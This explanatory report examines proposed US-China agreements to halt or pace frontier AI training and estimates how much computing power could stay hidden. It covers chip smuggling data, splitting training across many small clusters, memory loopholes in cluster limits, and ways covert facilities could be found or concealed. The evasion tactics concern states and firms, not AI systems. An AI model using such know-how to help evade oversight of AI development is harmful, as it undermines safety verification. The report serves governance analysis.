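# When an AI Pause Is Only Partly Obeyed: Covert Projects and Uneven Compliance

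## What an AI development agreement would restrict, and how it can partly fail

An AI development agreement is a proposed arrangement between states to stop or slow the building of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. Advocates want time to learn how to keep these systems under human control, and they doubt that any company or country will take that time while a rival keeps building. No such agreement is in force, but researchers outside government have written detailed proposals, including draft treaty text. These proposals center on the United States and China, where most frontier AI work takes place.

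Anyone drafting such an agreement has to plan for partial success. Some computing hardware may stay hidden, some states may not join, and some members may cheat or comply slowly. The harm from these lapses depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much hardware an evader could keep and how long others would take to notice. Most published figures are estimates by people who advocate a particular plan, and they rest on that plan's assumptions.

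### Why the proposals regulate chips and training runs

Developers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting its billions of numerical parameters to improve its output. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

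An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If each chip sustains 40 percent of that rate, ten thousand H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, while sixteen would need about five years. A government that knows where the large clusters are therefore knows roughly who could carry out a large run, and how soon.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their case for verification on this link. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track software, which anyone can copy.

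Restricting hardware is not enough, because algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability from less computation, or more capability from the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a fixed limit on computation would permit steadily more capable models. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

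A transparent project develops AI in declared data centres that the other parties to an agreement can inspect. A covert project is AI development hidden from those parties when the agreement forbids it or requires it to be declared. Keeping trade secrets from competitors does not make a project covert, since a company can do so and still admit inspectors. A covert project can also operate in a declared data centre if its operators misreport what they do there.

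### The halt drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Their draft agreement would halt all frontier AI development until agreed conditions are met. Its stated aim is to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think may take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They mainly fear misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

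The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This is its permitted ceiling, the largest training run that an agreement allows at a given time. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but smaller runs need neither. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody would be allowed to train either of them again from scratch. People could keep using existing models.

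To enforce the limits, the member states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Any cluster larger than 16 H100e (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the assumptions above, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. A small operator could therefore pass the approval threshold without breaking the rule on cluster size, but would need years to reach the prohibited level.

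Because of algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification. They expect governments to enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which would be easier because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized runs that the agreement allows, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

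The draft leaves the chips in existence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens the breakout time, which is the time a violator would need to go from what is permitted to a dangerous capability. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still running, the detection lag plus the time to respond has to be shorter than the breakout time. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and the moment other parties have evidence they will act on. Idle chips also create an overhang, unused capacity that would allow a sudden jump in AI capability if restrictions ended.

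Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they did not claim it would remain so. The scheme controls training but not the running of finished models. They say that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to restrict its use, by more invasive means.

### The paced scaling of Plan A

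The second design comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which published the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through paced scaling. Transparent projects keep advancing under a shared capability limit, which the parties raise on agreed terms.

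Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, describes the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. He thinks controlling supply is feasible because few companies design AI chips (Nvidia and Huawei, for example) and few factories make them (including those of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China). The monitoring equipment for the data centres does not exist yet, and he estimates that it is one to two years away.

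Once the audits work, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models inside the inspected sites. Both governments raise the permitted ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it, under heavy guard, to work on aligning its successors.

In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he wants to buy time by prohibiting rapid, automated AI research that would shorten the path to superintelligence to a few years. He also wants frontier training centres to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, and several companies in several countries to reach comparable capability. MIRI's draft would suppress much of the knowledge that Plan A would make public.

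Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about this difference. One said that open research would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would achieve little. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would damage public scrutiny of AI risks. Another reply argued that if research were secret and only the US and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. That last point seems right, and it means that keeping research secret would give the two governments little protection from each other, even if it delayed everyone else.

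The argument for scaling at all is that a longer stop has its own risks. Alexander's main worry is that the deal would fall apart, and he points to the lapse of the New START nuclear treaty in 2026. He also worries about the falling cost of training and about the chips that inspectors miss, which the project estimates at 1.5 percent of the existing stock. During a halt, a violator who trains in secret gains on everyone who has stopped. Under paced scaling the transparent projects advance too, but the world then approaches dangerous capabilities on purpose, and inspectors must judge whether a model is above a moving capability limit, which is harder than adding up operations. Little of this is settled. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a current best guess and reports that team members had differing intuitions.

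### Four kinds of partial failure

Either agreement could go wrong in several ways at once, and these problems call for different remedies. For each problem, it helps to ask what would happen if governments had a perfect chip count, meaning an accurate and constantly updated record of every AI chip on earth and its location.

A complete count of chips would, by definition, leave none hidden. Hidden chips may be ones that nobody recorded before the agreement began, or the result of diversion, which means moving chips out of recorded supply or declared sites so that inspectors do not count them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so they disagree with planners who would focus on new production because it will soon dwarf the old stock. They do not trust voluntary declarations either, since the Chinese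 and US governments would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Even a perfect count would cover only specialised AI chips, and if algorithmic progress continued unchecked, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough for dangerous training.

Counting chips would not stop forbidden work on declared chips. An operator might report that a data centre is answering customers' questions while part of it trains a model above the permitted ceiling. Inspectors can use the number of chips to calculate the most operations a site could have performed and compare that with the operations it reported, but they still need a way to tell one kind of computation from another. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that Plan A's verification can do without trust. He writes that the parties would have to trust the monitoring hardware,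 the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the body that settles disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not yet exist. His objection does not rule out that such systems could work, but it shows that verification would require much more than counting chips.

An agreement does not bind states that have not joined it. A worldwide chip count would show members what those states own and help members enforce export controls, but non-members could use their chips as they like without breaking any promise. The two designs differ on how much this matters. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that an American pause alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the two powers without global enforcement would last until the next-closest developer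 caught up, probably in a couple of years. Alexander considers wider membership a "nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. If the agreement is meant to last a decade or more, his view is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' estimate unless the two powers also control the chips that everyone else can buy, as they would under Plan A.

The remaining kind is uneven compliance by members or firms. One government may inspect its companies strictly while another lets its companies miss deadlines. A company may read a rule narrowly or openly refuse to follow it. A member may also formally comply while letting others benefit from its technology, for instance through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A chip count would expose lapses involving chips, but it would not provide a reason to correct them. Friedman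 argues more broadly that no verification system can determine why a state should keep accepting an agreement as its leaders and relative power change.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI training or capability exists, and the United States and China are not known to be negotiating one, though they have begun to discuss AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first talks on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

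Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue that month. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The most specific result came from the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

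That understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not restrict any training run. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Both designs would need the two governments to administer the chip supply together, but each side treats chips as a means of competing with the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump said on 20 November that the two governments could work on joint safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit,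 signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). VOA reports that he has said he opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are voluntary, as is the White House accord that several of them signed in September.

Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a more modest proposal, that Washington use the talks to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

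## How much computing power could stay hidden

Inspectors need a list of chips before they can tell that any are missing, and no complete list exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that these were 10 to 20 percent of the total. It excluded systems with less than 1 percent of the performance of the leading supercomputer of their day. Governments could make a fuller list by demanding sales and customs records. They would still have to estimate the hidden stock by subtracting the chips they had found from the chips that ought to exist, and both numbers are uncertain.

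Estimates of China's computing power are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese firms use remotely, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e. A separate calculation based on the needs of Chinese models gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude. A secret stock of 500,000 H100e would be 18 percent of the estimate, well within that uncertainty.

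### Where the uncounted chips would come from

A government that saw an agreement coming could buy chips early and keep some of them away from the sites it meant to declare. Negotiations could give it a year or more to do this before inspections began. The sellers would still have records of these purchases. Plan A, as Alexander summarises it for Astral Codex Ten, relies on the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace chips outside the giant data centres. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, because the last accurate record names a buyer in another country who no longer has them.

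Making new chips in secret looks harder. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the process needs, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these few sites could count components at each stage of production and check that staff destroy the defective ones. China's growing domestic chip industry would need the same inspections.

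An evader could also pool consumer hardware. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has roughly a sixth of an H100's training speed, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 cards. A purchase of that size would be hard to disguise.

The remaining source of hidden computing power is the small machines that universities, companies and individuals own. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The other 1 percent is still many chips, but most of their owners have nothing to hide, and no evader controls more than a fraction of them.

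### What chip smuggling to China can tell us

The closest thing to a measured case is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which the United States has tried to prevent with export controls since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

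Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. On the export side, it built a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases come to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, according to press reports, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

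A smaller case shows how heavily such a count is discounted. The Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, by its reading of the plea deal, reached China.

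Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diversion (10 to 60 in a footnote), with a median of about 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on this assumption. If half of the alleged 282,000 H100e arrived, and that was a quarter of the real flow, the total would be 564,000. At a detection rate of 80 percent it would be 176,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.4 million. Epoch AI's own simulation of the export side gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the spread seems to come from the assumed detection rate.

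At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Journalists had found more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces in 2024, and some vendors described orders of a few hundred chips, or 2,000 in one case. With an allowance for users who import chips directly, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

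The headline figure averages simulated results from the two methods, with more weight on the export-based one. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because both methods draw on the same journalism and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the flow in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI reports that a ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100e in total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

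All of this is weak evidence about an agreement that both governments enforce. Selling a restricted chip is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise and buyers can run the chips in an ordinary data centre without fear of the local police. The United States has had to enforce its rules from outside. Under Plan A, the Chinese government and American inspectors would be looking for the chips together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling. A covert project would also have to keep its chips hidden and running for years, whereas a smuggler today only has to get them across a border.

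The comparison can also understate how much could stay hidden, because most smugglers are private businesses, while a government that decided to cheat could falsify its own records and punish anyone who talked. Tighter rules also raise the reward for evasion. When the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, by a press estimate that Epoch AI cites. Past smuggling would also make a first inventory harder. If Epoch AI is right, several hundred thousand H100e in China have no accurate sales record, and American inspectors would learn of them only if the Chinese government declared them or someone found them.

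### Estimates for an agreement

Two groups have estimated how much computing power would stay hidden under an agreement. A researcher on MIRI's technical governance team says nobody knows, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. This includes chips hidden before the agreement and consumer chips pooled for AI. The researcher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones.

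The AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval. The project assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

The AI Futures Project sets its deal in 2029, when it assumes the world will have about 200 million H100e. This is consistent with its earlier *Compute Forecast*, which projected 100 million by December 2027 after growth of 2.25 times a year. One more year at that rate would give 225 million. The table converts the figures for Plan A into chips, using 200 million as the total.

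| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the project's interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median that a reader of the supplement reports | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the project's interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Alexander's summary, applied to the world stock | 1.5% | 3 million |

The covert project in the scenario is a third the size of the reported median. Detection may explain some of the gap. When the reader raised the 1.5 million figure, the project's side replied that it did not yet account for detection.

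Alexander's 1.5 percent looks like the top of the project's interval, rounded up, rather than a central estimate. This fits his wording in Astral Codex Ten, where he says the United States could be confident that "at least 98.5%" of China's chips were in inspected sites and treats the rest as the most that China could hide. But he applies the percentage to China's chips rather than the world's, which makes the amount much smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it has the same share in 2029, 1.5 percent of its chips would be 270,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the 3 million in the table.

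China's small share of the world's computing power also makes the high end of the interval seem hard to reach. A hidden stock of 1.4 percent of the world total would be about 15 percent of China's computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, which would leave China with at most 6 percent of the world total. The hidden stock would then be almost a quarter of China's computing power. Chinese companies would notice if that much disappeared from their data centres. The high end is more plausible if most of the hidden chips are new purchases that never entered a commercial data centre.

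MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100e is much lower than the AI Futures Project's, probably because it refers to a smaller world stock of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and MIRI's range would be 0.05 to 2.3 percent of that, so the two groups roughly agree on the share that could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project's number is higher mostly because it assumes a deal in 2029, after three more years of chip production. If Scher and colleagues are right that the absolute number is what matters, every year of delay before a deal makes the problem worse.

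### Clusters too small to register

An evader could run many separate clusters, each within MIRI's 16-H100e limit. One cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred would take 18 days if they could work together with no loss of efficiency. The hundred clusters would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices.

Separate sites training a model together would lose some speed in practice, because they have to exchange updates over slower connections than those inside a data centre. Some training methods reduce this problem by giving each site a complete copy of the model and combining the sites' results only occasionally. The size of the model then depends on each site's memory, and a limit set in H100e is a poor guide to memory because it measures speed.

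An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them have 1,280. The older A100 is about a third as fast, but its larger-memory version also has 80 gigabytes. Fifty of these A100s therefore count as only 16 H100e but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, before counting temporary data, so the fifty A100s could hold a model of up to 250 billion parameters, compared with 80 billion for the sixteen H100s.

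MIRI has since added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, alongside the 16-H100 limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s. An unregistered site could then hold only sixteen A100s, or about 5 H100e. An evader with A100s would need around 320 sites to match the hundred that were enough before, and a model too large for one site would need fast links between several. The chips would cost the same, but each extra site needs premises, power and people, and is another place where someone might notice. An evader who already has H100s would need no more sites than before.

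Under either definition, this method works better for a small evader than for a government with a large stock, because spreading 500,000 H100e across clusters of 16 would take more than 31,000 sites.

### How a hidden stock shrinks

A hidden stock that receives no new chips shrinks, because chips fail and the operators cannot openly order replacements. The MIRI researcher knew of no good estimates of how fast this happens, so the rates that follow are assumptions. The example here starts with the 500,000 H100e hidden in 2029 in the Plan A scenario, out of a world stock of 200 million, and assumes that 10 percent of the surviving hidden chips fail each year.

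| Years after the deal | Hidden H100e still working | Share if the world stock stays constant | Share if the world stock grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 295,000 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 174,000 | 0.09% | 0.0015% |

Chip failures alone would shrink the hidden stock slowly. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, which is just as defensible a guess, 369,000 of the hidden H100e would still be working after ten years. Operators could also make the stock last longer by keeping some chips as spares, though they would have less computing power in the meantime. The table holds the world stock constant by assuming that factories replace the declared chips that fail. If an agreement closed the factories, those chips would not be replaced, and at equal failure rates the hidden share would stay at 0.25 percent.

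Growth in legal production reduces the share much faster. At the 2.25-fold yearly growth in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, the hidden share would fall to 0.04 percent in two years. This helps the transparent projects under paced scaling, but it doesn't reduce what the hidden chips can do by themselves, and algorithmic progress can increase that even while chips are failing.

Growth also gives a covert project more chances to restock. In the first year of the table's last column, factories would have to make about 120 million H100e, 100 million to expand the stock and 20 million to replace failures (if declared chips fail at the same rate). The hidden stock would lose 50,000, which the project could replace by diverting one new chip in 2,400. By the fifth year, with output at about 600 million, one chip in 12,000 would be enough. The hidden stock would shrink only if factory inspectors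 kept diversion below these rates, so their inspections would have to become more accurate each year.

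## How hidden projects are found, and how long it takes

Factory inspectors will miss some diverted chips, and they can do nothing about chips that disappeared before inspections began. To find those chips, the other parties have to look for the project that uses them. This is a separate task from checking that declared data centres do only the work their owners report, because even a perfect record of every calculation at those sites might not reveal an undeclared warehouse.

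### Four checks and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out four checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At declared data centres, verifiers would check that operators did the work they reported, that this work obeyed the rules, and that the chips were not also used for another large job. Verifiers would also check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large number of chips spread across many places.

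A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks and will probably choose the easiest. Suppose verifiers would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites but find only 20 percent of hidden data centres. A well-informed violator would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 percent chance of being caught. But Baker and colleagues note that a violator could also combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

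They propose six layers of verification, each of which should be able to cover all four checks by itself. Three are technical:

- Security features built into the chips could sign a record of what each chip computed.
- Network taps, which are devices that copy data passing between chips, could show whether the traffic fits the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use, while verifiers rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

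The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments could start these soon, whereas the technical layers need years of development. Current chips are not secure enough for their own reports to be trusted. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The best network taps would require new hardware around the chips, and power sensors could miss a small job because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort.

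Taps and sensors do not help with chips that verifiers do not know about. For these, the technical layers depend on tracking each chip from the factory, or on a lock that stops a chip from working unless verifiers regularly confirm that its owner is complying. A lock would disable a diverted chip anywhere, but chips hidden before the agreement would not have one.

### Following the chips

In supply-chain accounting, inspectors look for missing chips, but they do not have to check every one. If 0.25 percent of the chips on a register were missing, a random check of 1,000 would reveal at least one absence about 92 percent of the time. Owners would have to keep broken chips for inspectors to see, because otherwise they could claim that any missing chip had broken and been thrown away.

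*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips after the first count. Inspectors could visit data centres and install cameras, which needs no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. CNAS has suggested that the United States require foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China.

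In principle, this method can detect hidden projects of any size, because a registered chip is missing whether it sits in a small office or a hall of 100,000. It can't detect chips that were never registered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate the size of that gap. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

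Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, mainly because a large training run could be split across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. There may therefore be no single large building to find, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. Baker and colleagues add that electricity would be harder to account for than chips because it has many other uses.

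These are good reasons to rely on chip accounting for chips made after an agreement begins. They are weaker for chips sold earlier, especially smuggled ones, which someone would have to search for.

### The smallest data centre that a search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, try to establish where such a search stops working. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing people from using monitored chips to break the rules, preventing them from acquiring new chips outside the monitored system, and finding capacity that is already hidden. For each problem, they look for the size of training run or facility below which enforcement fails.

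Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could solve the first two problems even for small facilities. Inspectors can monitor chips individually and, if all else fails, cut the power to a site or stop chip production. As facilities get smaller, finding hidden capacity becomes impractical first, so it sets the agreement's limit. They put that limit at roughly 10,000 H100e if nobody is actively hiding the facility. In a post announcing the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden training needs more computing power than that.

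The table shows their reasoning. The last column is a separate calculation of how long each facility would take to reach the limit in MIRI's draft, assuming the same 40 percent chip utilisation as before.

| Facility | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres worldwide | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 above this size | 3 days |
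| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above this size | 29 days |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size | 290 days |

Analysts using satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100e fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

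Electricity records can also help reveal a hidden data centre, because it draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. An AI cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Analysts also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a cheating government could block it or falsify the records. A site that generates its own power might not appear in the records.

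Active concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Hiding a facility can also create new ways for the project to be exposed. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which might require help from one of the few companies that have built one, and someone at that company could reveal the project.

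Judging by the last column of the table, searching for buildings could not enforce MIRI's limit, since even a cluster in a shipping container could reach it in under ten months. Enforcing a limit this low would depend almost entirely on chip records and on people who know about the project. Plan A's covert project is easier to find because it is larger. At the power use in the table, its 500,000 H100e would draw 500 megawatts. Splitting them into groups of 10,000 would take 50 sites, each with its own builders and technicians. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so the visible signs of a given amount of computing power will shrink.

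### Inspectors, informants and spies

Inspectors inside a building can recognise a cluster of almost any size, but first they have to choose the right building. If they made 500 random visits a year to sites on a list of 20,000 data centres, they would have a 2.5 percent chance of visiting any particular one that year, and a hidden site might not be on the list. Inspections are therefore most useful after a tip. Baker and colleagues treat inspections and satellite images as supplements to their six layers, because a project with strong security could defeat both. How many inspections are enough is partly a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, as War on the Rocks points out in discussing the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks.

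Whistleblowers can expose a project of any size in any location, but a report is more likely when more people know the secret. Published papers on AI models list 287 contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each person independently had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 5 percent for a team of 50, 25 percent for a team of 287 and 71 percent for a team of 1,254.

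A government could lower these chances further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between verifiers and employees, along with anonymity and rewards for people who come forward. The meetings would work better at declared companies than in a covert project, because verifiers cannot arrange to meet staff they don't know about. Interviews have the same limitation, but some employees of declared companies may know colleagues who left for unexplained jobs.

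Tracking key researchers relies on the same idea. If an experienced AI engineer stops publishing, leaves a job or moves to an isolated place, verifiers can ask why. The method suits projects that need scarce experts, but it fails if a government trains unknown people or AI does most of the research. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken every method that depends on people, although they expect some humans to remain as managers, builders and maintenance workers. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both.

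Intelligence agencies can look for a project without the other government's permission. They recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers, so they can sometimes find a small project that leaves no trace visible from outside. But they may fail for years against good counterintelligence, and they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing a source. IFP recommends that American agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally, which suggests it thinks their present methods are inadequate.

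AI may both help and hinder intelligence work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill the world with disinformation, which would make human sources more valuable. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate.

### The chance of discovery over time

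If the other parties have the same independent chance p of discovering a project each year, the project stays hidden for T years with probability (1−p)^T. Their chance of finding it within T years is therefore 1−(1−p)^T.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 6.6 years |
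| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 3.1 years |
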